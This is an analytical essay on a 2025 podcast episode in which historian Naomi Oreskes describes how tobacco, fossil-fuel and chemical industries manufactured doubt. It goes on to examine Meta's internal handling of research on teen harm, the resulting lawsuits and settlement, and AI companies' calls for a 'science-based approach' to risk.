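# Naomi Oreskes on "Your Undivided Attention": "Weaponizing Uncertainty" (2025)

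## The episode and the tobacco and fossil-fuel methods it describes

"Weaponizing Uncertainty" is a 51-minute episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention* in which hosts Tristan Harris and Daniel Barcay interview Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard University. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns for changes in how technology companies design and release their products, published it on 20 March 2025. The episode is about manufactured doubt, which is uncertainty about a product's harm that interested parties create or exaggerate to delay regulation. Its subtitle is "How Tech is Recycling Big Tobacco's Playbook". The "playbook" is the set of methods for producing doubt that one industry after another has used, and that historians first documented in detail for tobacco.

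Oreskes talks mostly about tobacco, fossil fuels and chemicals, and the hosts supply most of the technology examples. The hosts are not neutral interviewers, since the Center campaigns about social media and the risks of artificial intelligence. One of them tells Oreskes early on that she is there as a kind of vaccine against industry tactics. This is a reason to check her account of the older industries before extending the comparison to newer ones.

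### Merchants of Doubt and The Big Myth

Oreskes wrote *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) with the historian Erik Conway. Its main characters are four American physicists who gained influence during the Cold War through work on weapons and rockets. Oreskes and Conway first noticed them as opponents of climate science, then found that they had also attacked the science on tobacco. Frederick Seitz, the only one Oreskes names in the interview, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences and Rockefeller University. She attributes the tobacco work to all four men, though Seitz and S. Fred Singer did most of it.

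The two historians became suspicious partly because physicists were arguing so far outside their field, and partly because of where they were doing it. The physicists asked ordinary questions, such as how large a sample was or how robust a model was. But they pressed them with unusual aggression, and in the *Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune* and *Forbes* instead of at conferences or in scientific journals. An attack on climate science even appeared in *Women's Wear Daily*.

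Oreskes says, based on the archives, that ideology rather than money motivated the physicists. In their private papers, they wrote about freedom rather than debating how good the evidence was that smoking causes cancer. They feared that if the government could ban tobacco advertising, the First Amendment would be next, and that if it could ban smoking in public places, it would soon tell people where to live and which cars to drive. They saw regulation to protect health or the environment as a back door to communism. Their public statements served both their aim of limiting government and the cigarette companies' aim of selling cigarettes.

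*The Big Myth* (2023), also written with Conway, extends the argument from four men to American business as a whole. Oreskes says that business groups have presented regulation as a threat to freedom for about a century, in fights over child labour, worker safety, tobacco and pesticides. One of her examples is the treatment of Adam Smith, who argued at length in *The Wealth of Nations* for regulating banks and warned that factory owners, left to themselves, would pay starvation wages. Oreskes says that some economists at the University of Chicago still acknowledged this in the 1920s and 1930s, but that by the 1950s the university's economists were producing editions of Smith without those passages. She answers the claim that any rule starts a slide towards tyranny with a reply from a 1930s debate among neoliberals, that nobody who wants stop signs is trying to abolish driving.

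Some claims in the episode are less well supported than others. Oreskes said carmakers claimed that seat-belt laws would destroy the US car industry. The Center for Humane Technology later noted that it could not verify that language, though it found the claim consistent with the industry's stance. When a host suggested that people on the left also complain of over-regulation, such as environmental rules that delay new housing, Oreskes answered that opposition to regulation comes almost entirely from the right and from business, though she allowed exceptions, particularly in California. The evidence she gave, a recent conversation with an urban historian about the real-estate industry, is thin for so broad a claim.

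### From claimed uncertainty to calls for more research

In Oreskes's account, the central method is to argue about whether anyone really knows yet if a product is safe, rather than about whether it is safe. An industry whose product does harm will lose an argument about safety, but it can hold out far longer in one about uncertainty. A scientist who answers honestly has to admit that some uncertainty remains, and so starts on the defensive.

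In December 1953, executives of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly, according to Kayser-Bril (2026) in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. A 1969 memorandum from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson summed up the policy as "Doubt is our product". Brulle, Franta and colleagues (2026) quote it in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, a submission to the US Supreme Court in support of Boulder, Colorado, which is suing Suncor and ExxonMobil over climate damage. They also quote a 1978 pamphlet in which the industry said scientists had not determined what causes cancer.

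Oreskes signed the submission, so it is advocacy and not independent support for her. But the evidence against the tobacco companies does not depend on it. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major tobacco companies had broken racketeering law through a decades-long scheme to deceive the public about smoking. An appeals court upheld the relevant part of the ruling in 2009.

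For fossil fuels, the documents are similar but the legal position is weaker. In August 1988, less than two months after NASA scientist James Hansen warned Congress about global warming, an Exxon memorandum advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Ten years later, a team at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, drafted a plan that said victory would be achieved when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. Both texts show intent fairly plainly, but Brulle and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided the merits of Boulder's claims.

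Once the claim of uncertainty is circulating, the industry's side can invite a scientist to debate it on television or in a newspaper. Oreskes says scientists tend to accept because they believe in open discussion and feel they have nothing to hide. They lose by accepting, because the audience comes away thinking that a controversy exists. She offers no documented case of this, and neither she nor the hosts address the obvious problem that a scientist who refuses can look evasive.

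Calls for more research are even harder to resist, because research is what scientists do and there are always open questions. Oreskes's example is the climate research programme that the first President Bush set up around 1990. She thinks it fed the idea that it was too soon to act, even though in 1992 Bush signed the UN climate convention, which committed the United States to acting on existing knowledge. She called it the Global Climate Research Program, a minor error that the Center corrected to the US Global Change Research Program. The example is weak because a government created the programme, and Oreskes said the decision was not necessarily malicious.

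The tobacco industry provides better ones. A 1954 memorandum from the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton shows that the industry founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to deal with a "public relations problem". It used the same approach decades later, when smouldering cigarettes were causing deadly fires and legislators wanted to require "fire-safe" cigarettes that would be less likely to start them. Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne (2012), reporters at the *Chicago Tribune*, found that the industry backed a federal bill for another study against a rival bill that would have forced quick changes. Fire officials with ties to the industry criticised the test methods that federal scientists were developing. According to an internal R.J. Reynolds report, the lack of a standard test had helped delay such laws in 12 states.

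### Front groups, and who paid for Citizens for Fire Safety

A front group is an organisation that poses as independent, or as a citizens' movement, while an industry funds or runs it. The practice is also called astroturfing. Oreskes's example is Citizens for Fire Safety. She says the tobacco industry created and wholly funded the group to shift the blame for house fires from cigarettes to bedding, and that firefighters paid by the industry spoke for it. She says the group also helped to put flame retardants in children's pyjamas.

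The group was a front for chemical companies. Callahan and colleagues found only three members in its tax and lobbying records: Albemarle, ICL Industrial Products and Chemtura, the world's largest makers of flame retardants. Between 2008 and 2010 it took in about $17 million, all from membership dues and assessments and the interest on them. Wilce reported that when the group closed later in 2012, a notice on its website named the same three companies as its founding members. By the years the tax and lobbying records cover, cigarette makers had little reason to pay for such a group, since states were passing fire-safe cigarette laws and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, had shut down in 1999.

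The group's methods were as bad as Oreskes suggests. In 2011 its star witness, the burn surgeon David Heimbach, told California legislators about a seven-week-old girl who died after a candle set fire to a pillow that lacked flame retardants. The baby did not exist, and Heimbach later told the reporters that the story was anecdotal and that he had not been under oath.

The tobacco industry did work through a group in the fire service, the National Association of State Fire Marshals. Peter Sparber, a former vice president of the Tobacco Institute, helped to organise the association in 1989 and joined its executive board, nominally as a volunteer. For several years he billed the Institute $200 an hour for the work, and he passed it the marshals' internal documents. With his help the marshals petitioned in 1992 for federal rules requiring flame-retardant furniture. Oreskes tells a similar story,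 but she uses a different name for the group and talks about pyjamas rather than sofas. The association also fits the definition of a front group less neatly, because the marshals were real public officials. One of the founders, Tom Brace, regrets taking the industry's money but insists that the marshals argued matters out and made their own decisions.

Oreskes treats two organisations as one, and the Center, which corrected other statements of hers, did not correct this one. The error is serious for a historian whose argument depends on who paid whom. But the accurate account is better evidence of a playbook than hers, because it shows particular people carrying the methods from one industry to another. When the tobacco industry no longer needed the furniture argument, Sparber took on flame-retardant makers as clients and kept working with the marshals. Citizens for Fire Safety hired as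 its executive director Grant Gillham, who had earlier advised tobacco executives.

### The consumer's fault, and the scientist's

According to the personal-responsibility argument, harm results from users' choices, not the product's design. Oreskes's main example is BP's advertising campaign inviting people to calculate their own carbon footprint. She has nothing against people reducing their footprints, but she objects that the campaign shifted responsibility from the company that sells the fuel to the driver who burns it, while the industry was fighting fuel regulation and tax credits for electric cars. She says a choice made under those conditions is only partly free.

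Tobacco companies had used the same appeal. They could hardly tell customers that cigarettes would kill them, so they asked whether Americans wanted the government to decide if they smoked, using images of flags and the Statue of Liberty. The lead industry's version was cruder. Its representatives blamed childhood poisoning on "slum dwellings and relatively ignorant parents", a phrase that Brulle and colleagues take from the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz.

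Unlike the earlier methods, this one does not require disputing any fact. A company can concede that its product is harmful and still argue that adults should be free to choose it. A host made a similar point, describing the trick as turning a conversation about facts into one about values. The values question can be fair, and people who take no industry money disagree about how far the state should protect adults from themselves. Oreskes's argument is strongest when the company has worked to limit the choice for which it then holds the customer responsible.

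The last method Oreskes describes is attacking scientists directly. The attackers call researchers crooked or say they are in it for the money. They also compare themselves to Galileo, persecuted for telling the truth, although they speak for some of the richest corporations in the world. Oreskes says such attacks began in fields whose results pointed towards regulation, among them tobacco, pesticides, the ozone hole and climate, and have spread to science in general since *Merchants of Doubt* appeared. She names no scientist as a target and does not trace how the attacks spread, so her account of them remains an informed impression.

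### Genuine doubt and manufactured doubt

About a third of the way through the episode, a host says he "bristles slightly" at treating doubt as the problem, because honest inquiry depends on it and some long-term studies do take 20, 30 or 40 years. His objection raises the question of what separates manufactured doubt from ordinary doubt.

Oreskes agrees that doubt, which people in other settings call curiosity, is a strength of science. The merchants of doubt turn it into a weakness by insisting that, unless the science is completely certain, nobody knows anything and nobody can act. That demand is unreasonable because people marry, buy houses and save for a retirement they may not live to see, all without certainty. The host worries that scientists under attack respond by claiming more certainty than they have, which Oreskes calls a big mistake. She says scientists should admit the uncertainty,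 and governments should decide on the best information available and be ready to adjust, an approach she calls adaptive management.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants certainty before acting. It is less help with a critic who wants somewhat more evidence before an expensive rule takes effect. That position can be reasonable, but a clever lobbyist would take it too. To tell the two apart, we need to compare what people said in public with what they knew or wanted in private, which Oreskes does in her historical work but not in her reply. Exxon's 1988 memorandum is damning because it recommends what to emphasize. But outsiders seldom have comparable evidence while a controversy is still running. The *Tribune* reporters could reconstruct the tobacco companies' dealings with the fire marshals because the companies had made 13 million documents public after settling lawsuits.

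A critic writing in Asterisk ("Merchants of Certainty") goes further than the host and accuses Oreskes and Conway of helping to drive honest uncertainty out of climate politics. The critic argues that nobody knows how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be, and that this risk was always reason enough to act; the economist William Nordhaus called his book on the subject *The Climate Casino*. According to the critic, after *Merchants of Doubt* advocates began to treat talk of uncertainty as a form of denial. They relied on firm thresholds with no physical basis, an implausibly high emissions scenario, and studies tying single disasters to climate change. The critic also says that climate change came to be blamed on a few companies that could be sued, rather than treated as a problem everyone shares. The critic's main evidence is a 2012 workshop in La Jolla, California, hosted by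 Oreskes and the Union of Concerned Scientists, where participants looked to tobacco lawsuits as a model for climate cases.

Oreskes and the critic barely disagree about uncertainty as a reason to act, and her comments on Your Undivided Attention are close to what the essay says. The essay's dates also weaken its argument. According to the essay, campaigners adopted the target of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2008, Nordhaus suggested the two-degree limit in 1975, and the high-emissions scenario dates from 2007. A book published in 2010 cannot have caused any of these, though it may have encouraged people to rely on them.

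Oreskes says the UN climate convention has failed mainly because of the fossil-fuel industry's resistance. The critic accepts that organised denial is real but thinks the larger obstacle is the world's dependence on fossil fuels, which supplied about 90% of primary energy in 1990 and supply 87% today, together with voters' reluctance to pay for the change. Oreskes's reply does not address this disagreement. The memoranda prove that companies tried to delay action, but not how much faster governments would have moved otherwise, so Oreskes has not shown that the industry's resistance was the main cause.

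### Who benefits

Asked how ordinary people can protect themselves, Oreskes recommends asking who benefits from a claim and what interest the speaker has. She acknowledges her own interest in selling books, which earn her about a dollar a copy. Climate scientists, she says, earn the same salary whether or not they call the problem serious, while fossil-fuel companies stand to make trillions by continuing their business. A host adds that people accused the Center of profiting from alarm after it gave a talk on AI risk, and likewise compares how much each side stands to gain.

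Oreskes has interests besides book royalties. On the podcast, she mentioned her books but not the law firms she has consulted for. Scientific American reported that a study she co-wrote on Exxon's climate forecasts notes her paid consulting for Sher Edling, a law firm that represents local governments suing oil companies. Harvard's Salata Institute lists consulting for two more law firms, Downs Law Group and Robbins Geller, and a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund, though it cautions that some of the activities it lists may be unpaid. She has also appeared as an expert witness in US courts. In *Testimony for the U.S. Select Committee on Climate Change*, submitted to senators in writing, Oreskes (2019) answered the charge of being an activist by saying that she represented "no group, no political party, no NGO".

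She should have mentioned them, given the advice she was offering. Still, the omission is much less serious than what Sparber did with the fire marshals, since the Sher Edling work was on record in a published paper and anyone can look up the Harvard list. The Center has an interest too, because a campaigning group needs the public to believe in the harms it campaigns against, though it has far less money at stake than the companies do.

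Oreskes concedes that people sometimes ask "who benefits?" in a hostile spirit. The same question was behind the tobacco industry's charge that scientists were in it for the money. The answer tells a listener whose claims to check, but the listener still has to check them. Asking who benefits can also miss people whose interest is not financial. By Oreskes's account, Seitz and the other physicists acted from fear of government, which she learned from their letters.

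## Social media companies and research on harm to young users

The episode contains little about social media itself. One host dismisses parent-education programmes and appeals to personal choice, the technology industry's version of the personal-responsibility argument, as distractions from how companies design their products. Much more has come out since March 2025, most of it through lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

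### The plan to turn academics against Jonathan Haidt

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, wrote *The Anxious Generation* (2024), which blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers. He supports banning social media for children under 16. In 2023, Meta staff discussed a "whisper strategy" against him, according to Qué!'s *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026). The aim, as quoted in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, was to get the academic community to "disavow" and "turn against" him. Notes of the discussion became public in October 2026 through a federal court in California.

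Auerbach (2026), in *Meta’s Jonathan Haidt ‘smear campaign’ is Big Tech overreach*, attributes the most damaging line to Curtiss Cobb, a vice president of research with a doctorate in sociology, who appears to have said of the academics, "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" Another participant hoped to get "Gellman to write a take-down piece", presumably meaning Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University. Auerbach points out that the participants were members of a research team, not Meta's top leadership. This weakens the notes as evidence of company policy, but it is still concerning that the people in charge of Meta's own science talked this way.

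The notes record what some staff wanted, but nobody has shown that Meta carried out the plan. Gelman says nobody at the company ever contacted him about Haidt, and calls the plan "absolutely horrible". Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book harshly in *Nature*. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, says that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to shape her public statements. She was responding to a London *Times* article that she read as suggesting otherwise. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to her in the notes, and observes that the *Times* never claimed Meta had paid her. The article only made her criticism look suspicious by placing it next to the notes.

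Researchers in this field faced such suspicion long before the notes came out. As a graduate student, danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, oversaw a review of research on online dangers to children for a task force. boyd (2026) writes in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* that Richard Blumenthal, then a state attorney general, disliked the findings and told her to find different data. A reporter for the television programme *Frontline* later told boyd that she had been assigned to expose boyd as falsifying data for the technology industry. The reporter found nothing and dropped the story. boyd, who still thinks Haidt is wrong, did work in the industry for much of her career, though never at Meta, which she considers "unethical to the core".

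Critics of Haidt now face much the same accusation that the tobacco industry made against scientists, and Meta's staff made it more believable. Heer (2026), in *‘No One Paid Me to Disagree With Jonathan Haidt’*, believes the critics' denials but thinks the notes have damaged the discussion anyway. A listener who asked Oreskes's question, "who benefits?", would be inclined to suspect Odgers, since Meta plainly benefits from her conclusions, however she reached them.

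### Studies that Meta stopped or hoped to shape

The same papers contain less lurid material that matters more for the science. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at Irvine, quotes it at length in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026). Meta researchers were running a study of young people's social and emotional lives with the University of Chicago, and complained that the company's lawyers were trying to "block or redesign" it. They asked whether the lawyers would allow a study that asked only about social support and other positive outcomes, and whether they could follow people over time if the study was not specifically about Facebook or Instagram. They had gathered that the lawyers would not approve a longitudinal study (one that follows the same people over months or years) "of any kind".

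A survey that asks only about benefits cannot find harm, and a short study will probably miss harm that builds up slowly. O'Connor infers that the lawyers feared what the research might find. The quoted messages come from frustrated researchers and do not give the lawyers' reasons, which could have involved children's privacy as well as legal liability. Whatever the reasons, the company gave up the kind of evidence that would best answer the question.

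Staff also discussed proposing a study of social media and youth mental health to the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. They wanted to "get credit" for proposing it and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". If they could not influence the Academies enough, they would work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*). This plan comes closest to the podcast host's complaint. A study of teenagers and social media that leaves out product features can only find explanations in the teenagers, their families or their circumstances.

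Another of her examples is weaker. When comparing survey questions, Meta staff preferred to ask whether the company's interests match those of parents, rather than how well it solves problems on its platforms. They already knew that company messaging could shift answers to the first question. Picking flattering questions for an opinion poll is ordinary public relations and much less serious than obstructing health research.

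All of this nearly stayed secret. Staff had copied lawyers into many of the discussions, which let Meta withhold them as confidential legal communications. The plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The judge ordered Meta to review 300 withheld documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

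*Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes a 2020 study called "Project Mercury", based on a filing by US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta called off further work and decided internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. But one staff researcher wrote that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. In the version published by RNZ (2025), staff also gave private assurances about the study to Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the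 tobacco industry "doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone responded that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. The objection has some force, because people who quit Facebook know they have quit, and those who have read that it is harmful may expect to feel better and then report that they do. A week without Facebook is also weak evidence of what years of Instagram do to a 14-year-old. But the usual response to a flawed study of an important question is to run a better one, and the filing alleges that Meta did not.

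The plaintiffs' lawyers chose which messages to quote, so the filings are best read with some caution. POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs* makes this point about a similar filing in Los Angeles, where most of the quoted documents were incomplete and many remained sealed. In one much-repeated message, quoted in the headline of The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026), a user-experience specialist told a colleague that Instagram is a drug. The message shows that an employee was alarmed, but it doesn't establish that Instagram is addictive.

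### Selective publishing, selective funding and design bias

A company can also influence research that it does not stop. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to do this without faking anything. They already believed, before the October 2026 papers came out, that technology companies were following the tobacco industry's example.

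In selective publishing, a company studies its product in many ways and releases mostly the results it likes. Meta has published work suggesting that Facebook helps people cope with grief, improves well-being and gets voters to the polls. These findings may all be true and still leave readers with too favorable an impression. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. The bans came during a surge in hate speech around the 2020 protests that later faded on every platform, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from Facebook about a failed attempt to reduce hate speech, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was the company's first attempt or only the first that appeared to work.

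With selective funding, a company supports researchers whose topics and methods already suit it, so nobody has to interfere with their work, and they don't have to lie or change their minds. The funded researchers publish more and win promotion, and their approach becomes more common. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise, which is real but also convenient for a maker of sugary drinks. In technology, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to research that Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. Such research can be useful, but it treats users' behaviour as the problem.

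Design bias comes from choices about a study, including whom to study, for how long, and what counts as a finding. For example, in some experiments people take a short break from a platform. If harm builds up over years, a few weeks away may not undo it, and the study will underestimate it. Project Mercury could have underestimated harm for the same reason, whereas its participants' expectations would have led it to overestimate harm.

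Their most precise example concerns statistical thresholds. In research on the 2020 US election, leaving the platform led to a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that if leaving had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1.5% of the time. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. But anyone who tests 20 outcomes at that threshold should expect about one false alarm even if there are no real effects. The election researchers were testing many outcomes, so they corrected for this and got an adjusted value, q, of 0.076. Roughly, if they had accepted every result at least this strong, they would have expected about 7.6% of them to be false alarms. Since 0.076 is above 0.05, they did not count the change in votes as significant.

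Meta's researchers had used looser thresholds for statistical significance when looking for benefits. They used the ordinary threshold of 0.05 in studies that found Facebook raised turnout, and 0.1 in a study of well-being. The Trump result, at 0.015, would have passed both, so by the standards Meta applied to benefits, Facebook did change how people voted.

The correction is good practice, so the problem is more the lenient tests for benefits than the strict one for harms. The papers were separate, and the mismatch does not prove that anyone chose a threshold to get a particular answer. But a reader who compares "Facebook raises turnout" with "Facebook had no significant effect on the vote" is comparing results that had to meet different statistical standards.

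### How much of the research has industry ties

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how involved companies are in the field. They collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, then searched public records for disclosable ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A tie was disclosable if a company had funded, collaborated with or employed an author recently enough that the journal's rules would require the author to declare it. The limit was three, four or five years, depending on the journal.

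They found that 49% of the articles had at least one author with such ties. Readers could have identified a link to industry in only 20% of the articles from the authors' employers, competing-interest statements, funding notes and acknowledgements. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

The study's figure of about 80% for articles with a tie somewhere is partly an estimate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues first added the academics who had edited the papers, which brought the number of articles with a known tie to 194, or about 66%. Reviewers are usually anonymous, but among 82 who had let journals publish their names, about 30% had recent ties. If each of the other 101 articles had two reviewers and each reviewer had a 30% chance of a tie, about half of those articles would have at least one. This rough calculation gives a total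 of about 83%. The published estimate is 79.9%, with a range of 74% to 85%, and it depends on the assumption that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

A tie is also much weaker than the word "influence" suggests. An article about Twitter counts as tied if one of its authors recently wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years. The study compares topics and does not establish that authors with ties reach conclusions more favorable to the companies. It found that ties were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Ties were about as common in mental health research as in the field as a whole, so the study provides no evidence that companies have concentrated their ties in the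 subject on which they face the most lawsuits.

On the other hand, the 49% is probably too low. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. The failure to disclose is the most solid finding, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Readers cannot judge whether a tie matters if they don't know about it.

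### What remains uncertain about harm to teenagers

Odgers argues that the science does not support Haidt's claim that digital technology is rewiring children's brains and causing an epidemic of mental illness. She quotes a National Academies committee's finding that research linking social media to health shows "small effects and weak associations". She does not deny that children come to harm online, but she thinks violence, trouble at school and economic hardship are stronger predictors of mental illness. She notes that the number of American children who lost a parent to drugs or guns more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. boyd, who has worked with the counselling service Crisis Text Line, adds that some teenagers in crisis would lose a lifeline if adults took away their phones.

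Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch speak of "mountains of evidence" of direct and indirect harm, a phrase quoted in Haidt's newsletter, After Babel. The two sides disagree partly about what small average effects mean. The committee suggested that the weak associations may reflect a mix of good and bad experiences. If social media helps some teenagers and hurts others, the average effect can be close to zero even though some are seriously harmed. That possibility is a reason to study particular features and vulnerable groups, but it does not show that social media caused the general rise in mental illness that Haidt describes.

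Odgers's reliance on the National Academies is awkward because Meta hoped to shape a study there. The passages O'Connor quotes describe a plan but do not show that Meta influenced the committee or its conclusions. Odgers also cites her own many years of research.

A company can try to manufacture doubt about a question that is already unsettled. Tobacco executives had to dispute strong evidence, but Meta's staff had an easier job because independent researchers already disagreed with Haidt. The company needed only to promote those researchers' views and avoid studies that might prove them wrong. Comparing a company's public statements with its private knowledge, which worked in Exxon's case, can expose such an attempt. But Meta's staff may not have known whether social media harms teenagers, so the comparison cannot settle that question.

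If Meta's lawyers kept researchers from following teenagers over several years, the company is partly responsible for the lack of good long-term studies and cannot fairly cite it as a defence. It would be just as wrong to assume that the missing studies would have found serious harm.

### What the courts have decided

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer-protection law, including by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Meta said it would appeal.

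The New Mexico verdict is the closer parallel to the tobacco cases because it concerned what the company told the public. That jury did not have to decide whether social media has made teenagers in general more depressed. The Los Angeles jury did consider whether the product caused harm, but only to one person with her own history. A jury can reasonably conclude that a product harmed her while researchers still disagree about its effect on millions of others.

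A larger trial opened in August before a federal court in northern California. Lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of covering up internal research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). The case was about the features Meta built, not the content users posted (Michigan Public, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). The states said Meta had designed those features to encourage compulsive use, which earns it more money from advertising. Meta insisted it had a long history of protecting its youngest users (Associated Press, *Meta defends its child safety efforts*, 2026).

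A document from the trial supports the host's complaint about personal choice better than anything in the episode. MLex (2026) reported that jurors saw an internal admission that Meta relied mainly on users to switch on its safety tools, and that this had been "ineffective". One reason given was the need to "minimize harm to the ecosystem". Meta was leaving safety to families while some of its staff believed this was not working.

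The jury never gave a verdict. On 26 August the states announced that Meta would pay up to $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, settling claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, as calculated in AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The settlement will change Facebook and Instagram more than either verdict did, but it contains no finding that Meta hid evidence or that its products made teenagers ill. Thousands of other lawsuits against social media companies make similar claims, and O'Connor reports that the plaintiffs are still trying to obtain thousands more of Meta's documents.

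## AI companies and the call for a "science-based approach"

The episode's main exchange on AI begins with a host of *Your Undivided Attention* criticizing OpenAI. He recalls that when whistleblowers left the company with safety concerns, it answered that it believed in a science-based approach to AI risk. He thinks this cast the critics as science-fiction thinkers, worried about *Terminator* scenarios instead of real dangers. He wonders how people can spot such a move when the phrase sounds so reasonable.

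Calls for a scientific approach make Oreskes a little nervous because the phrase can be an excuse to put off regulation, but she would first want to know who is using it and what they mean. She does not accuse OpenAI of anything.

### What OpenAI said in 2024

The host gives no names or dates. The best match is a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", signed by more than a dozen current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted companies to drop agreements that stop former staff from criticising them, and to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply that it was proud of its record and believed in "our scientific approach to addressing risk". OpenAI also called rigorous debate crucial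 and repeated its support for government regulation.

The reply does not mention science fiction, and mocking the employees' fears would have been awkward. In their letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, they list human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI and point out that AI companies had acknowledged the same risks.

An earlier statement is closer to what the host describes. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, left OpenAI, complaining that safety was taking second place to new products. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* took this to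 mean that they would rather test products as they develop them than anticipate a hypothetical future system. A company that takes this approach will be slower to act on dangers nobody has observed yet. But Altman and Brockman also spoke of "serious risks", so the host was interpreting OpenAI's attitude more than reporting its words.

The more suspicious word in the June statement is "our". The employees complained that AI companies police themselves, and a company still does that when it judges its products by its own scientific approach.

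### The chemical industry, and who can understand AI

Oreskes compares AI with the chemical industry of the early and mid-twentieth century. Chemicals transformed textiles, medicine and manufacturing, often with real benefits, but she thinks governments regulated many of these chemicals too lightly. Her example is PFAS, the long-lasting synthetic compounds often called "forever chemicals". She says DuPont knew long ago that they were potentially harmful and were getting everywhere, and that the industry fought disclosure and regulation.

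The comparison with chemicals suits AI better than the one with tobacco. Cigarettes have few benefits to weigh against their harm, so a government can simply aim to reduce smoking. With chemicals and AI, it has to keep the useful products while finding the dangerous ones. Oreskes adds that this search gets harder with time. Everyone now lives in a "chemical soup", so researchers have no unexposed group for comparison and struggle to work out what any one compound does. Researchers could face the same difficulty with AI if nobody measures its effects until nearly everyone uses it. However, the charge against DuPont depends on what the company privately knew, and Oreskes offers no similar evidence about an AI company.

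She also objects to a "shocking and horrible" remark about AI that she attributes, with some hesitation, to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. She was probably thinking of a television interview from May 2023. Futurism quotes Schmidt as saying that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible", and that nobody in government could get regulation right. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Schmidt feared "premature regulation" and wanted the key players to agree among themselves to avoid a race to the bottom.

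Oreskes replies that intelligent people who are willing to work can learn the risks, as they have with chemicals and climate change. She says engineers must be involved because they know the technology best, but they don't necessarily know how it will affect children or jobs, or how to write a good law. This convincingly answers what Schmidt said in 2023. But she called the remark recent when it was nearly two years old, and Schmidt had since moved towards her position. In December 2024 he said that governments have a role and that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions", as Confino (2024) reported in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*.

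### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

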